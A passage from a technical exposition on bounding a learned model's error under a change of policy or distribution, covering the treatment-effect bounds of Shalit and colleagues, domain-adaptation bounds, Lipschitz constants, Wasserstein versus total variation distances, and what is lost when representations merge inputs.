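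Their network computes a shared representation $\phi$ and passes it to two separate output networks, one for each outcome. Let $e_1$ be the average error of the treated-outcome predictions on treated patients, let $e_0$ be the average error of the untreated-outcome predictions on untreated patients, and let $u$ be the share of patients treated. Their Lemma 1 bounds the error $e_{CF}$ that the model would have if the doctors reversed every decision:

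$$e_{CF}\le(1-u)\,e_1+u\,e_0+B_\phi\cdot\mathrm{IPM}_G\bigl(p_\phi^{\text{treated}},\,p_\phi^{\text{untreated}}\bigr).$$

This is the bound derived above, applied twice. After the reversal, the model has to predict treated outcomes for the patients who went untreated, a share $1-u$ of the total, and untreated outcomes for the rest. Both applications transfer predictions between the same two groups, so they use the same distance, and their weights, $1-u$ and $u$, add up to 1. In a randomised trial the two groups have the same distribution, so the distance is zero and the inequality becomes an equality.

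Their Theorem 1 turns this into a bound on the error in the treatment effect itself. Let $\tau(x)$ be the true average effect for patients with characteristics $x$ and $\hat\tau(x)$ the model's estimate. With squared error as the loss,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat\tau(x)-\tau(x))^2\bigr]\le2\Bigl(e_0+e_1+B_\phi\cdot\mathrm{IPM}_G\bigl(p_\phi^{\text{treated}},\,p_\phi^{\text{untreated}}\bigr)-2\sigma^2\Bigr).$$

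The factor of 2 arises because the error in an effect is the difference between the errors in two predicted outcomes, and the square of a difference is at most twice the sum of the squares. We need each outcome's error averaged over all patients. The data supply it for the patients in whom that outcome was observed, and Lemma 1 bounds it for the others. When we add the two parts, the weights $u$ and $1-u$ combine and leave $e_0+e_1$. The term $\sigma^2$ is a lower limit on the random variation in outcomes. This variation inflates $e_0$ and $e_1$ but is not an error in the effect.

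Both results assume the records include every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If doctors acted on an impression they never wrote down, treated and untreated patients with identical records could respond differently, and $f$ would no longer be the same function for both groups. Shalit and colleagues note that data alone cannot test this assumption. The same problem arises when a log omits part of the state that the logging policy used.

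Johansson, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Weighted Representations for Generalization Across Designs*, restate the result for policies in general. Each input now pairs a patient's characteristics with a treatment. The data distribution $p$ comes from the historical policy, and the policy distribution $q$ comes from the policy under study. They also allow weights on the logged examples. Weights equal to the density ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ make the distance zero and the bound exact, but this is importance sampling again, which has high variance. Their method instead learns weights that allow a nonzero distance in exchange for lower variance. Their setting has a single decision per patient. With a sequence of decisions, obtaining samples from $q$ is itself a problem.

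### The bounds from domain adaptation

Shalit and colleagues acknowledge that their result resembles earlier bounds by Ben-David and colleagues, published in 2007 and 2010, for domain adaptation. In that problem, a developer has labelled examples from one source, such as reviews of books, and wants a classifier that works on another, such as reviews of kitchen appliances, for which there are no labels. The bound has the form

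$$\mathrm{err}_q(h)\le\mathrm{err}_p(h)+D(p,q)+\lambda.$$

Here $h$ is the classifier, and $D$ is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the class under consideration, between the probabilities that the pair disagrees under $p$ and under $q$. $D$ is an integral probability metric whose test functions equal 1 where two classifiers disagree and 0 elsewhere, so it never exceeds total variation. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of errors under $p$ and $q$ that any single classifier in the class achieves.

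The proof compares $h$ with that best classifier, $h^*$. Whenever $h$ is wrong under $q$, either it disagrees with $h^*$ or $h^*$ is wrong too. The probability of disagreement is at most $D$ higher under $q$ than under $p$. Whenever the two disagree under $p$, at least one is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

We can apply this bound to features without assuming that the representation is invertible. If $\phi$ discards something the labels depend on, no classifier on the features does well, so $\lambda$ is large. But $\lambda$ depends on labels from the new source, which the developer doesn't have. The bound from Shalit and colleagues has no such term, but it requires an invertible representation and includes a constant $B_\phi$ that is also unknown.

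### The IHDP experiment

The theory suggests training a network to minimise its error on the data plus a weight times the distance between the two groups' features. Shalit and colleagues tested this on a dataset from the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP), a randomised experiment on whether specialist home visits improved children's later test scores. Jennifer Hill had adapted the dataset in 2011 by removing a biased subset of the treated children, so the groups no longer matched. This left 747 children, 139 of them treated, with 25 recorded characteristics each. The outcomes were simulated, so the true effect for every child was known, and Shalit and colleagues averaged their results over 1,000 sets of simulated outcomes.

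They also used Jobs, a dataset on job training and unemployment. The effect of job training on each person is unknown, so they measured policy risk, which is the expected loss in value when people receive job training only if the model predicts that it will help them. All the results below are for people whose data was not used to fit the model, and lower is better.

| Method | IHDP, individual effects | IHDP, average effect | Jobs, policy risk |
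|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, one per group | 2.5 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Bayesian regression trees | 2.3 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Network without the penalty | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Network with an MMD penalty | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Network with a Wasserstein penalty | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The Wasserstein penalty reduced the error in individual effects by a fifth, from 0.95 to 0.76. Most of the improvement over the older methods came from the network, which reached 0.95 without the penalty. The penalty made little difference to the error in the average effect on IHDP and none to policy risk on Jobs. The team suggested that the gain on Jobs was small because they could evaluate the models only on the randomised part of that dataset, where the groups already matched.

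Johansson and colleagues, three of whom had written the earlier paper, returned to IHDP with 100 sets of simulated outcomes. Their network had an error of 0.81 with an MMD penalty and equal weights on all examples, even though they chose the penalty's strength using the test error. They described the gain from the penalty alone as marginal over a wide range of strengths. Learning the weights as well reduced the error to between 0.65 and 0.67. They also criticised the original bound as loose because the distance between the groups does not shrink as the dataset grows, so penalising it can bias the model however much data there is.

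The benchmark is limited as evidence because all the simulated outcomes share the same 747 children, and the methods could rank differently under another rule for generating outcomes. Murakami and colleagues compared the same two kinds of network on other simulated data, with 50,000 people and three treatments that could be combined. In the scenario where the models had access to every relevant characteristic, the errors in the three single-treatment effects were 0.12, 0.12 and 0.13 without the Wasserstein penalty and 0.13, 0.13 and 0.14 with it. They fixed the penalty's strength in advance and measured only average effects, for which the IHDP results had also shown little benefit.

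### Recent versions of the lemma

Murakami and colleagues extend the lemma from two groups to many. With three treatments that a person may or may not receive, there are eight combinations and 28 pairs of groups to compare. They prove the bound derived above for each pair, so the error of the predictions for one combination, when applied to people who received another, is at most the error on the original group plus $B_\phi$ times the distance between the two groups' features. The same $B_\phi$ has to work for all eight combinations. Their training penalty is the average of the 28 distances.

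*CAETC* (Nguyen, Robles-Granda and Varshney, 2026) uses total variation instead. It predicts how a patient would respond to different treatments over time, given the patient's history up to a given step. Its version of the lemma adds $2S\cdot\mathrm{TV}(p_\phi,q_\phi)$ to the error on the data, where $S$ is the largest expected loss at any input. When the loss is never negative, as with squared error, $S\cdot\mathrm{TV}(p_\phi,q_\phi)$ is enough.

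They then replace total variation with an upper bound based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences from each distribution to a mixture of the two. For the two Gaussians and an equal mixture, this divergence is about 0.11. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the term they add is 0.94, although the average loss can change by at most 0.383. Adding this term to the error of 0.3085 in the earlier step-function example gives a bound of about 1.25, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

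A bigger difficulty is that the training objective conflicts with an assumption of the bound. Nguyen and colleagues train the representation against a classifier that tries to identify each patient's next treatment from the features, which in theory minimises a Jensen–Shannon divergence between the groups. But their bound assumes an invertible representation, which can't change that divergence. Their proof uses this fact when it replaces the distance between histories with the distance between features. If training does lower the divergence, the representation is no longer invertible and the bound doesn't apply. Training could also fool a classifier of limited power without changing the divergence.

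Their experiments are consistent with this concern. On simulated outcomes built from intensive-care records, an ordinary recurrent network had an average error of 0.554, and one with an older form of adversarial balancing had an average error of 0.578. They attribute such failures to lost information about the patients. Their own method also trains the network to reconstruct the current inputs from the features, which pushes the representation towards invertibility, and its error was 0.535. In a test on simulated lung-cancer patients, removing the balancing from a version of this method raised the average error from 8.89 to 9.43. Individual runs varied by about 1, so the benefit of balancing is uncertain even there.

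## The Lipschitz conditions that make the bound informative

With 1-Lipschitz test functions, the bound adds $B_\phi\cdot W_1(p_\phi,q_\phi)$ to the error on the logged data. We can estimate $W_1$ from samples of features, but $B_\phi$ depends on errors that the log may not contain. If $B_\phi$ is too large, the bound exceeds the largest possible error and is uninformative.

### The scale constant for Wasserstein-1

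Dividing a function by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz. The smallest valid $B_\phi$ is therefore the Lipschitz constant of the error as a function of the features, $f(\psi(z))$. A step of length $s$ in feature space moves the input by at most $\mathrm{Lip}(\psi)\,s$, and this changes the error by at most $\mathrm{Lip}(f)\,\mathrm{Lip}(\psi)\,s$, so

$$B_\phi\le\mathrm{Lip}(f)\cdot\mathrm{Lip}(\psi).$$

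This product can be far larger than the true constant. In the lamp example, $\phi$ divides the brightness by 1,000, so the inverse multiplies it by 1,000. The product is then 1,000, although the true constant is 1 because the error doesn't depend on brightness. The product gives a bound of $1{,}000\times0.1=100$ on the rise in error, the same bound we get without any representation.

The product formula can never beat a comparison of the raw inputs. To see why, take the cheapest way of moving $p_\phi$ onto $q_\phi$ and apply $\psi$ to every start and end point. This gives a way of moving $p$ onto $q$ in which each distance has grown by a factor of at most $\mathrm{Lip}(\psi)$. Hence

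$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\cdot W_1(p,q)\le\mathrm{Lip}(f)\cdot\mathrm{Lip}(\psi)\cdot W_1(p_\phi,q_\phi).$$

A representation tightens the bound only if we know something more about $f$, such as which parts of the input it ignores.

### The constants in the treatment-effect bound

Shalit and colleagues calculate $B_\phi$ differently in their appendix. A change in the features affects both the model's prediction and the distribution of the outcome, and they bound each effect separately.

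| Constant | What it limits | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| $K$ | Change in the outcome's probability density per unit of input | The environment |
| $K_L$ | Change in the loss per unit of prediction | The choice of loss |
| $M$ | The loss integrated over all outcomes, for any one prediction | The loss and the range of outcomes |
| $bK$ | Change in the prediction per unit of features | The upper layers |
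| $\rho$ | How far the inverse stretches small steps | The representation |

The calculation of $\rho$ uses the singular values of the Jacobian of $\phi$, which are the factors by which $\phi$ stretches small steps in different directions. Shalit and colleagues first rescale $\phi$ so that its largest singular value at any input is 1. The inverse undoes each stretch, so the direction that $\phi$ shrinks most is the one that $\psi$ stretches most:

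$$\sigma_{\max}\bigl(J_\psi(\phi(x))\bigr)=\frac{1}{\sigma_{\min}\bigl(J_\phi(x)\bigr)}.$$

The proof uses $\rho$, the largest value of $\sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$ over all inputs, as a limit on how far the inverse stretches. This step fails if both singular values are taken at the same input. In one dimension there is only one singular value, so the ratio is always 1, but the inverse can stretch much further than that. For inputs between −3 and 3, the slope of $\phi(x)=\tanh(x)$ is 1 at 0 but only about 0.01 at 3, so the inverse has a slope of up to about 101. The proof works if $\rho$ is instead the largest singular value at any input divided by the smallest at any input, which is about 101 here.

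With that correction, the two effects are easy to add up. Moving one unit in feature space changes the prediction by at most $bK$, and so changes the loss by at most $K_L bK$. It also changes the outcome's density by at most $\rho K$, which adds at most $M\rho K$. Therefore

$$B_\phi\le K\,(K_L b+M\rho).$$

The paper's lemma states the limit as $K_L K(M\rho+b)$, but when $K_L$ is below 1, the proof supports only a larger limit. The paper's bound on the error after the doctors reverse every decision has a spare factor of 2, so it still follows if $K_L$ is at least 1/2. The final bound on the error in the treatment effect has no spare factor, so it needs the larger limit whenever $K_L$ is below 1.

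Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and the loss is squared error, so $K_L=2$ and $M=1/3$. Also let $K=b=1$. For the tanh representation, the limit on $B_\phi$ is about 36. Since the loss never exceeds 1, the bound can be informative only if the distance between the feature distributions is below 0.028. For a representation that only rotates the inputs, $\rho=1$ and the limit is 2.3.

A developer can reduce $b$ by making the upper layers flatter, but Shalit and colleagues point out that a less flexible model may fit the data worse. The developer can't control $K$, and the log provides evidence about $K$ only where it has data.

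The MMD bound assumes that the average outcome and its standard deviation belong to a kernel's function space, and that $\phi$ corresponds to a bounded linear map between function spaces. The squared error then belongs to a larger space whose kernel is the square of the original one, so the MMD in the bound has to use the squared kernel. In the Gaussian example, this lowers the MMD only from 0.421 to 0.403.

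### Rescaling the features

In the Gaussian example, dividing the features by ten cut $W_1$ to 0.1 but raised $B_\phi$ to 10, so the bound stayed at 1.798. Shalit and colleagues prove that multiplying all features by a positive number multiplies $W_1$ by the same number.

Training algorithms don't know $B_\phi$, so they minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_p[f]+\alpha\cdot W_1(p_\phi,q_\phi)$$

with a fixed weight $\alpha$. Let $\alpha=1$. With the original features, the objective is $0.798+1=1.798$. With the rescaled features, it is $0.798+0.1=0.898$, and with $\phi(x)=x/1000$ it is 0.799. The model makes the same predictions in all three cases, and its error under the new policy is always 1.167. Training has halved the objective without reducing that error, and the objective is no longer an upper limit on it.

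In a real network, the upper layers can compensate for smaller features by using larger weights. Weight decay, which penalises the square of each weight, discourages this but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a model predicts $x$ by multiplying the feature $cx$ by the weight $1/c$. If the distance penalty is $c$ and the penalty on that weight is $0.001/c^2$, their sum is smallest at $c=0.126$, so training would shrink the features to about an eighth of their size without changing any prediction.

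Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019) encountered the extreme case in *DeepMDP*. They trained a representation together with a model that predicts the reward and the next state's features, and used $W_1$ to measure the error in the predicted features. This error is zero if $\phi$ maps every state to zero, and they report that gradient descent tended to reach that solution early in training. The reward loss then moved the representation away from zero. In a simple environment where an agent runs around a track, a good representation emerged after a few thousand iterations. They found collapsed representations much harder to escape in Atari games.

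### Normalisation and limits on the slopes

The simplest remedy is to fix the scale of the features. We can divide $\phi$ by its steepest slope, as Shalit and colleagues do, or divide each feature by its standard deviation on the data. Either method restores $W_1$ to 1 in the Gaussian example.

Neither method controls how $\phi$ scales different directions and regions relative to each other. Suppose the input has a second entry $y$ that the policy doesn't affect, and let $\phi(x,y)=(x/10,\,y)$. The steepest slope is already 1, so the first method changes nothing and $W_1$ is still 0.1. The second method handles this case, but a nonlinear $\phi$ can keep the standard deviation at 1 by spreading out a few inputs while giving the rest nearly the same value.

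A stronger remedy limits both $\phi$ and its inverse. If

$$c_1|x-y|\le|\phi(x)-\phi(y)|\le c_2|x-y|$$

for all inputs, then $W_1(p_\phi,q_\phi)$ lies between $c_1W_1(p,q)$ and $c_2W_1(p,q)$, and $B_\phi$ is at most $\mathrm{Lip}(f)/c_1$. Training can no longer make the distance arbitrarily small. One way to build such a network is from layers of the form $x+g(x)$, where $g$ has a Lipschitz constant $c$ below 1. Each layer then has a constant of at most $1+c$, and its inverse has a constant of at most $1/(1-c)$. These limits multiply, so ten layers with $c=0.5$ allow $\phi$ a constant of up to 58 and $\psi$ one of up to 1,024.

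Comparing features instead of inputs helped because $\phi$ could shrink irrelevant differences, but this guarantee limits how much it can shrink them. If $c_1=1$ in the lamp example, $\phi$ can't shrink the difference in brightness, so the feature distance is at least 100.

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value. If the activation functions have slopes of at most 1, every layer is then 1-Lipschitz, and so is the whole network. For $\phi$, this guarantees that $W_1(p_\phi,q_\phi)\le W_1(p,q)$, but it does not limit the Lipschitz constant of its inverse. For example, a matrix that preserves lengths in one direction and shrinks them by a factor of 1,000 in another has a largest singular value of 1, so normalisation leaves it unchanged.

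Spectral normalisation is more useful in the upper layers. It stops them from magnifying shrunken features, so shrinking the features also shrinks the range of predictions and raises the error on the data. But this protects only the differences needed to predict the logged data, so training can still shrink features along a direction that matters only under the new policy.

Gelada and colleagues instead use a gradient penalty, which increases the loss when slopes are steep at sampled points. The penalty is easy to apply to any network, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on the slopes, even at those points.

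### When a feature distance bounds total variation

Even with a correct $B_\phi$, the bound applies to only one error function. Most theorems in this area, including that of Shalit and colleagues, have this limit. A stronger bound, in which total variation is at most some constant times the distance, would cover every bounded error and the probability of every event, such as the gripper hitting a person. The weaker bound doesn't cover such events directly, because an event's indicator function isn't Lipschitz on continuous inputs.

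The point-mass example rules out the stronger claim for $W_1$ in general, but it does hold in four special cases.

If $G$ contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the distance is at least the total variation between the feature distributions. When $\phi$ is one-to-one, this total variation equals the one between the input distributions. Such a distance is hard to estimate from samples.

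Ding (2023), in *Lipschitz Variational Approximation of Total Variation Distance*, makes estimation easier by also limiting the slope of the test functions to some number $l$. The resulting distance approaches total variation as $l$ grows but never exceeds it. For the two Gaussians, test functions with values between 0 and 1 and slopes of at most 1 give a distance of 0.369, just below the total variation of 0.383. The gap is larger in Ding's comparison of an exponential distribution of rate 0.5 with the uniform distribution on $[0, 1]$. With $l=2$ and values between −1 and 1, half the distance is 0.510, while total variation is 0.607.

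Ding's distance is therefore a lower bound on total variation. It also still depends on the scale of the features, and dividing them by ten reduces it from 0.369 to 0.1. But it can tighten the weaker claim when we know both the range and the slope of an error.

**Separated features.** Suppose the features take only discrete values, and any two values that occur under either policy are at least $\delta$ apart. Turning $p_\phi$ into $q_\phi$ requires moving a probability of at least $\mathrm{TV}(p_\phi,q_\phi)$, and all of it travels at least $\delta$. Hence

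$$\mathrm{TV}(p_\phi,q_\phi)\le\frac{W_1(p_\phi,q_\phi)}{\delta}.$$

In the two-state example with A at 0 and B at 3, $W_1$ is 2.45 and $\delta$ is 3, so the limit $W_1/\delta$ is 0.817, which equals the total variation. Rescaling does not change the limit because it multiplies $W_1$ and $\delta$ by the same factor.

Features computed from camera images usually vary continuously, so no such $\delta$ exists. The smallest gap in a finite sample can't replace it, because the features of new inputs can fall between those already sampled. Rounding the features would create gaps, but it would also give some different inputs the same features.

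**Smooth densities.** A small $W_1$ can hide a large total variation only if the densities differ over short distances, as with the rapid waves of Madras and Sezer. Smoothness limits such differences. Acciaio, Hou and Pammer (2025), in *Estimating causal distances with non-causal ones*, credit Chae and Walker (2020) with a sharp bound of this kind and generalise it. For densities on a bounded region with $k$ integrable derivatives, total variation is at most a constant times

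$$W_1(p,q)^{k/(k+1)}.$$

The constant depends on the size of the densities and their derivatives. If $W_1 = 0.01$, then $W_1^{k/(k+1)}$ is 0.1 for $k=1$ and about 0.025 for $k=4$, so smoother densities give a tighter bound.

We can derive a simple version in one dimension by blurring both densities with Gaussian noise of scale $h$. Let $V$ be the average, over the two densities, of $\int|p'(x)|\,dx$, the total amount by which a density rises and falls. Blurring changes the two densities by at most $hV\sqrt{2/\pi}$ in total variation, adding the changes together. The total variation between the blurred densities is at most $W_1/(h\sqrt{2\pi})$, for a reason that the next case explains. Choosing the $h$ that makes the sum of these two limits smallest gives

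$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le2\sqrt{\frac{V\cdot W_1(p,q)}{\pi}}.$$

For the 100-peak wave and the uniform distribution, $W_1$ is only 0.0016, but $V$ is 202, counting the jumps at the ends of the interval. The limit is 0.64, twice the true value of 0.318. For $N(0,1)$ and $N(1,1)$, the limit is 1.008, which is uninformative even though both densities are very smooth. Rescaling the features doesn't change the limit, because dividing them by ten divides $W_1$ by ten and multiplies $V$ by ten.

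Ivkovic and Rásonyi (2025), in *Rate estimates for weighted total variation norm in terms of Wasserstein distances*, obtain powers arbitrarily close to 1 for densities whose derivatives of every order exist and fall off quickly. Their result uses $W_q$ with $q>1$, which gives more weight to long moves than $W_1$ does, and they say they do not know whether it extends to $W_1$.

Smoothness is hard to justify for a network's features. If a hidden layer has more units than the input has dimensions, its features lie on a lower-dimensional surface and have no density in the feature space. A ReLU unit can also output exactly zero for many different inputs.

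**Inputs generated with noise.** Suppose a hidden vector $z$, such as the true position of a cup, generates each input through a noisy process. Let $\kappa(A\mid z)$ be the probability that the input falls in an event $A$ when the vector is $z$. The process is the same under both policies, but the distribution of $z$ changes from $p_Z$ to $q_Z$. Suppose also that the distributions of inputs generated from $z$ and $z'$ differ by at most $L|z-z'|$ in total variation. Then

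$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le L\cdot W_1(p_Z,q_Z).$$

The proof uses a coupling, which is a way of drawing $z$ from $p_Z$ and $z'$ from $q_Z$ as a pair. Choose the coupling with the smallest average distance, so that $\mathbb{E}|z-z'|=W_1(p_Z,q_Z)$. For any event $A$,

$$|p(A)-q(A)|=\bigl|\mathbb{E}[\kappa(A\mid z)-\kappa(A\mid z')]\bigr|\le\mathbb{E}\bigl[L|z-z'|\bigr]=L\cdot W_1(p_Z,q_Z).$$

Taking the largest difference over all events gives the result.

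If the process adds Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma$ to $z$, the total variation between the inputs from $z$ and $z'$ is twice the probability that a standard normal variable lies between 0 and $|z-z'|/(2\sigma)$. The normal density never exceeds $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so this is at most $|z-z'|/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, and

$$L=\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

In the running example, we can treat $N(0,1)$ and $N(1,1)$ as the points 0 and 1 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 added. Then $W_1(p_Z,q_Z)=1$ and the bound is 0.399, close to the true value of 0.383.

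The limit $L\cdot W_1(p_Z,q_Z)$ on total variation is looser when the two distributions of $z$ have the same mean. *Asymptotics of smoothed Wasserstein distances* (2020) shows that as the variance $t$ of the added Gaussian noise grows, total variation falls like $1/\sqrt t$ if the means differ, but like $1/t$ if the means agree and the second moments differ. The limit always falls like $1/\sqrt t$.

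In this argument, $z$ is the cause of the input, and we can't simply replace it with the network's feature vector $\phi(x)$. Each input has only one feature vector, so the distributions of inputs given two different feature vectors never overlap, and the total variation between them is 1 however close the vectors are. With continuous features, the vectors can be arbitrarily close, so no finite $L$ satisfies the Lipschitz condition.

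The result can still help if $\phi(x)$ is an estimate of $z$ with average error $e_p$ on the data and $e_q$ under the new policy. By the triangle inequality,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le L\bigl(W_1(p_\phi,q_\phi)+e_p+e_q\bigr).$$

With $\phi(x)=x$ in the Gaussian example, both errors are 0.798 and the limit is 1.04, which is uninformative. Also, $e_q$ is an error under the new policy, which is the kind of quantity we wanted to bound.

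A developer could instead add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the features inside the network. The total variation between the upper layers' inputs under the two policies is then at most $W_1(p_\phi,q_\phi)/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$. Fixed noise also discourages the network from shrinking its features, because smaller features are harder to distinguish from the noise and the error on the data rises. However, the bound limits the change in the model's predictions, not in its errors, because the correct answers still depend on the original inputs.

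### Lipschitz assumptions in DeepMDP and later work

Gelada and colleagues make assumptions about the learned model instead of the environment. The model predicts rewards and next features from current features. They assume that, for any fixed action, moving one unit in feature space changes the predicted reward by at most $K_R$ and the predicted distribution of next features by at most $K_P$ in $W_1$, with $K_P<1/\gamma$.

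These assumptions limit how steeply the predicted value can vary. If two states have features at distance $d$, their predicted rewards differ by at most $K_Rd$. After one step the features are at most $K_Pd$ apart on average, so the next rewards differ by at most $K_RK_Pd$, with weight $\gamma$. Continuing in this way gives a geometric series and the Lipschitz constant

$$K_V=\frac{K_R}{1-\gamma K_P}.$$

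This applies to any policy that always chooses the same action, and Gelada and colleagues prove that it also applies to the model's optimal policy. Other policies need their own limits, because when a policy switches abruptly between actions, nearby states can lead to very different next states.

At $\gamma=0.9$ and $K_R=1$, $K_V$ is 1.8 for $K_P=0.5$, 10 for $K_P=1$ and 100 for $K_P=1.1$. The series no longer converges when $K_P$ is above 1.11. Gelada and colleagues call the condition relatively strong and note that it is unnecessary when episodes end after a fixed time.

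A developer can in principle enforce these assumptions, unlike the assumption about $K$ in the treatment-effect bound, because they concern a network that the developer builds. But the average-case guarantee requires knowing the model's prediction error under the policy being evaluated, which the log doesn't provide.

Gelada and colleagues also consider using total variation instead of $W_1$. The largest possible value then replaces $K_V$, so bounded rewards are enough and the model doesn't have to be smooth. But their guarantee that states with similar features have similar values no longer follows. They define total variation with a factor of one half, but their test functions range from −1 to 1, which would give twice that quantity. Their constant therefore needs doubling if rewards can be negative as well as positive.

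*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) averages the rewards and transitions over the actions of the policy under study, and assumes Lipschitz constants for these averages. It keeps the condition $K_P<1/\gamma$ and also requires that no action become more than $1/\gamma$ times as likely as before, which is about 1.11 times at $\gamma=0.9$. This limit on policy change makes it possible to bound the error under the new policy using prediction errors measured on the old policy's data. In the two-state example, however, the probability of "go" could rise only from 0.01 to about 0.011.

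They build the reward and transition networks from layers that are 1-Lipschitz by design, which controls the Lipschitz constant more firmly than a gradient penalty does. A continuous function on a compact space is not always Lipschitz, though they suggest it is. For example, $\sqrt x$ is continuous on $[0, 1]$, but its slope grows without limit near 0.

Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, study a change of environment instead of a change of policy. They assume that the value function has Lipschitz constant $L_s$ and that a second constant, $L_p$, limits how strongly the transition probabilities affect the distribution of states. Their bound on the resulting loss in value over $H$ steps includes the term

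$$H^2L_s(L_p+1)\cdot W_1,$$

where $W_1$ is the distance between the old and new transition probabilities. With $H=100$ and both constants equal to 1, the coefficient is 20,000. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss can't exceed 5,050, and this term alone exceeds that unless $W_1$ is below about 0.25. The result is another example of the weaker claim, because it limits a change in value and not total variation.

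### How large the constants are in trained networks

The usual way to get an upper limit on a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the limits for its layers. These products grow quickly, and a hundred layers with a limit of 1.5 each give a network limit of about $4\times10^{17}$.

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) shows how much a small limit on the Lipschitz constant can reduce a transformer's accuracy. With a limit below 2, a transformer trained on Shakespeare reached a validation accuracy of 60%. With a limit below 10, a 145-million-parameter model reached 21% on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. It matched the baseline only when the limit was raised to $10^{264}$. Replacing AdamW, a standard optimiser, with the newer Muon gave equal performance at a lower limit, whether the model was trained with weight decay or spectral normalisation.

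With $B_\phi = 10^{264}$ and an error between 0 and 1, the bound would be informative only for feature distances below $10^{-264}$. But $10^{264}$ is an upper limit on the model's true constant, which may be far smaller. The results also come from language models, so they are only indirect evidence about representations for control.

Suppose we pair features from the two policies so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. For the bound to hold, only the difference in error within each pair matters, so the error can have a steep slope in regions that neither policy visits. But we can't measure this difference directly, because one member of each pair comes from the new policy, where the correct answers are unknown.

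A Lipschitz constraint on the network also limits only how fast its predictions change, not how fast its error changes. In the Gaussian example, the model always predicts 0, so its Lipschitz constant is 0, but its error $|x|$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1 because the correct answer changes with the input.

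## What is lost when a representation merges different inputs

The bound so far assumes that the representation is one-to-one. Many representations are useful because they discard information, such as the background of an image, so they give different inputs the same features. The distance between the feature distributions can then miss part of the shift, and the bound needs another term.

### The data-processing inequality

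A one-to-one representation leaves total variation unchanged. When $\phi$ merges two inputs, however, an event that contains only one of them has no counterpart in feature space. The total variation between the feature distributions is therefore a maximum over fewer events, so

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_\phi,q_\phi)\le\mathrm{TV}(p,q).$$

This is the data-processing inequality. It also holds for KL, chi-squared and every other f-divergence. The density ratio at a feature vector is the average of the ratios at the logged inputs that share it, and averaging cannot increase their variation. In the two-state example, the ratio $q/p$ is 0.11 in A and 10.9 in B. If $\phi$ merges the two states, the average ratio is 1, as if the policy had not changed.

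$W_1$ and MMD can grow if $\phi$ magnifies the differences between inputs, but they can't measure a difference that $\phi$ has removed. Suppose an input has two independent coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which both follow $N(0,1)$ in the logged data. The new policy shifts $x_2$ to $N(1,1)$ and leaves $x_1$ unchanged, and $\phi$ keeps only $x_1$. Both feature distributions are then $N(0,1)$, so every distance between them is zero, even though the total variation between the input distributions is 0.383.

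### The missing term

To find what the feature distance leaves out, we can introduce a third distribution, $r$. To draw from $r$, draw a feature vector from $q_\phi$, then pick a logged input at random among those with these features. So $r$ has the new policy's features but the log's mix of inputs behind each feature vector. The change in average error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[f]-\mathbb{E}_p[f]=\bigl(\mathbb{E}_r[f]-\mathbb{E}_p[f]\bigr)+\bigl(\mathbb{E}_q[f]-\mathbb{E}_r[f]\bigr).$$

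In the first part, $p$ and $r$ have the same mix of inputs behind each feature vector, so only the average logged error at each feature vector matters. This average, $\mathbb{E}_p[f\mid\phi=z]$, is a function of the features. If it belongs to the test-function class after division by $B_\phi$, the first part is at most $B_\phi\cdot\mathrm{IPM}_G(p_\phi,q_\phi)$, as before. The second part is

$$\eta=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\phi}\bigl[\,\mathbb{E}_q[f\mid\phi=z]-\mathbb{E}_p[f\mid\phi=z]\,\bigr],$$

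and the full bound is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[f]\le\mathbb{E}_p[f]+B_\phi\cdot\mathrm{IPM}_G(p_\phi,q_\phi)+\eta.$$

In the two-coordinate example, let the error be 1 when $x_2>1/2$ and 0 otherwise. The average error given $x_1$ is 0.3085 on the data and 0.6915 under the new policy, so $\eta=0.383$, which accounts for the whole increase in average error.

The term $\eta$ is zero if $\phi$ is one-to-one, since each feature vector then comes from only one input. It is also zero if the error is the same for all merged inputs, as in the lamp example, where $\phi$ could have dropped the brightness altogether. It is zero, too, if the new policy doesn't change the mix of inputs that map to each feature vector.

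The same intermediate distribution gives an inequality for total variation. The distance from $p$ to $r$ is $\mathrm{TV}(p_\phi,q_\phi)$, because the two differ only in how often each feature vector occurs. The distance from $r$ to $q$ is the average distance between the conditional distributions. By the triangle inequality,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le\mathrm{TV}(p_\phi,q_\phi)+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\phi}\bigl[\mathrm{TV}\bigl(p(\cdot\mid z),\,q(\cdot\mid z)\bigr)\bigr].$$

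In the example, the two terms on the right are 0 and 0.383. If the error lies between 0 and $M$, then $\eta$ is at most $M$ times the second term. But using this limit for $\eta$ and total variation for the feature distance gives a bound at least as large as $M\cdot\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$, which is no better than comparing the inputs directly. To do better, we need to know something about how the error varies among merged inputs.

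### Matched features with the largest possible error

Without such knowledge, a model can appear to make no mistakes and still be wrong on every new input. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) construct an example in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* where the input is a single number. The logged inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 above −1/2. The new inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 below 3/2. A classifier that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no mistakes on either set.

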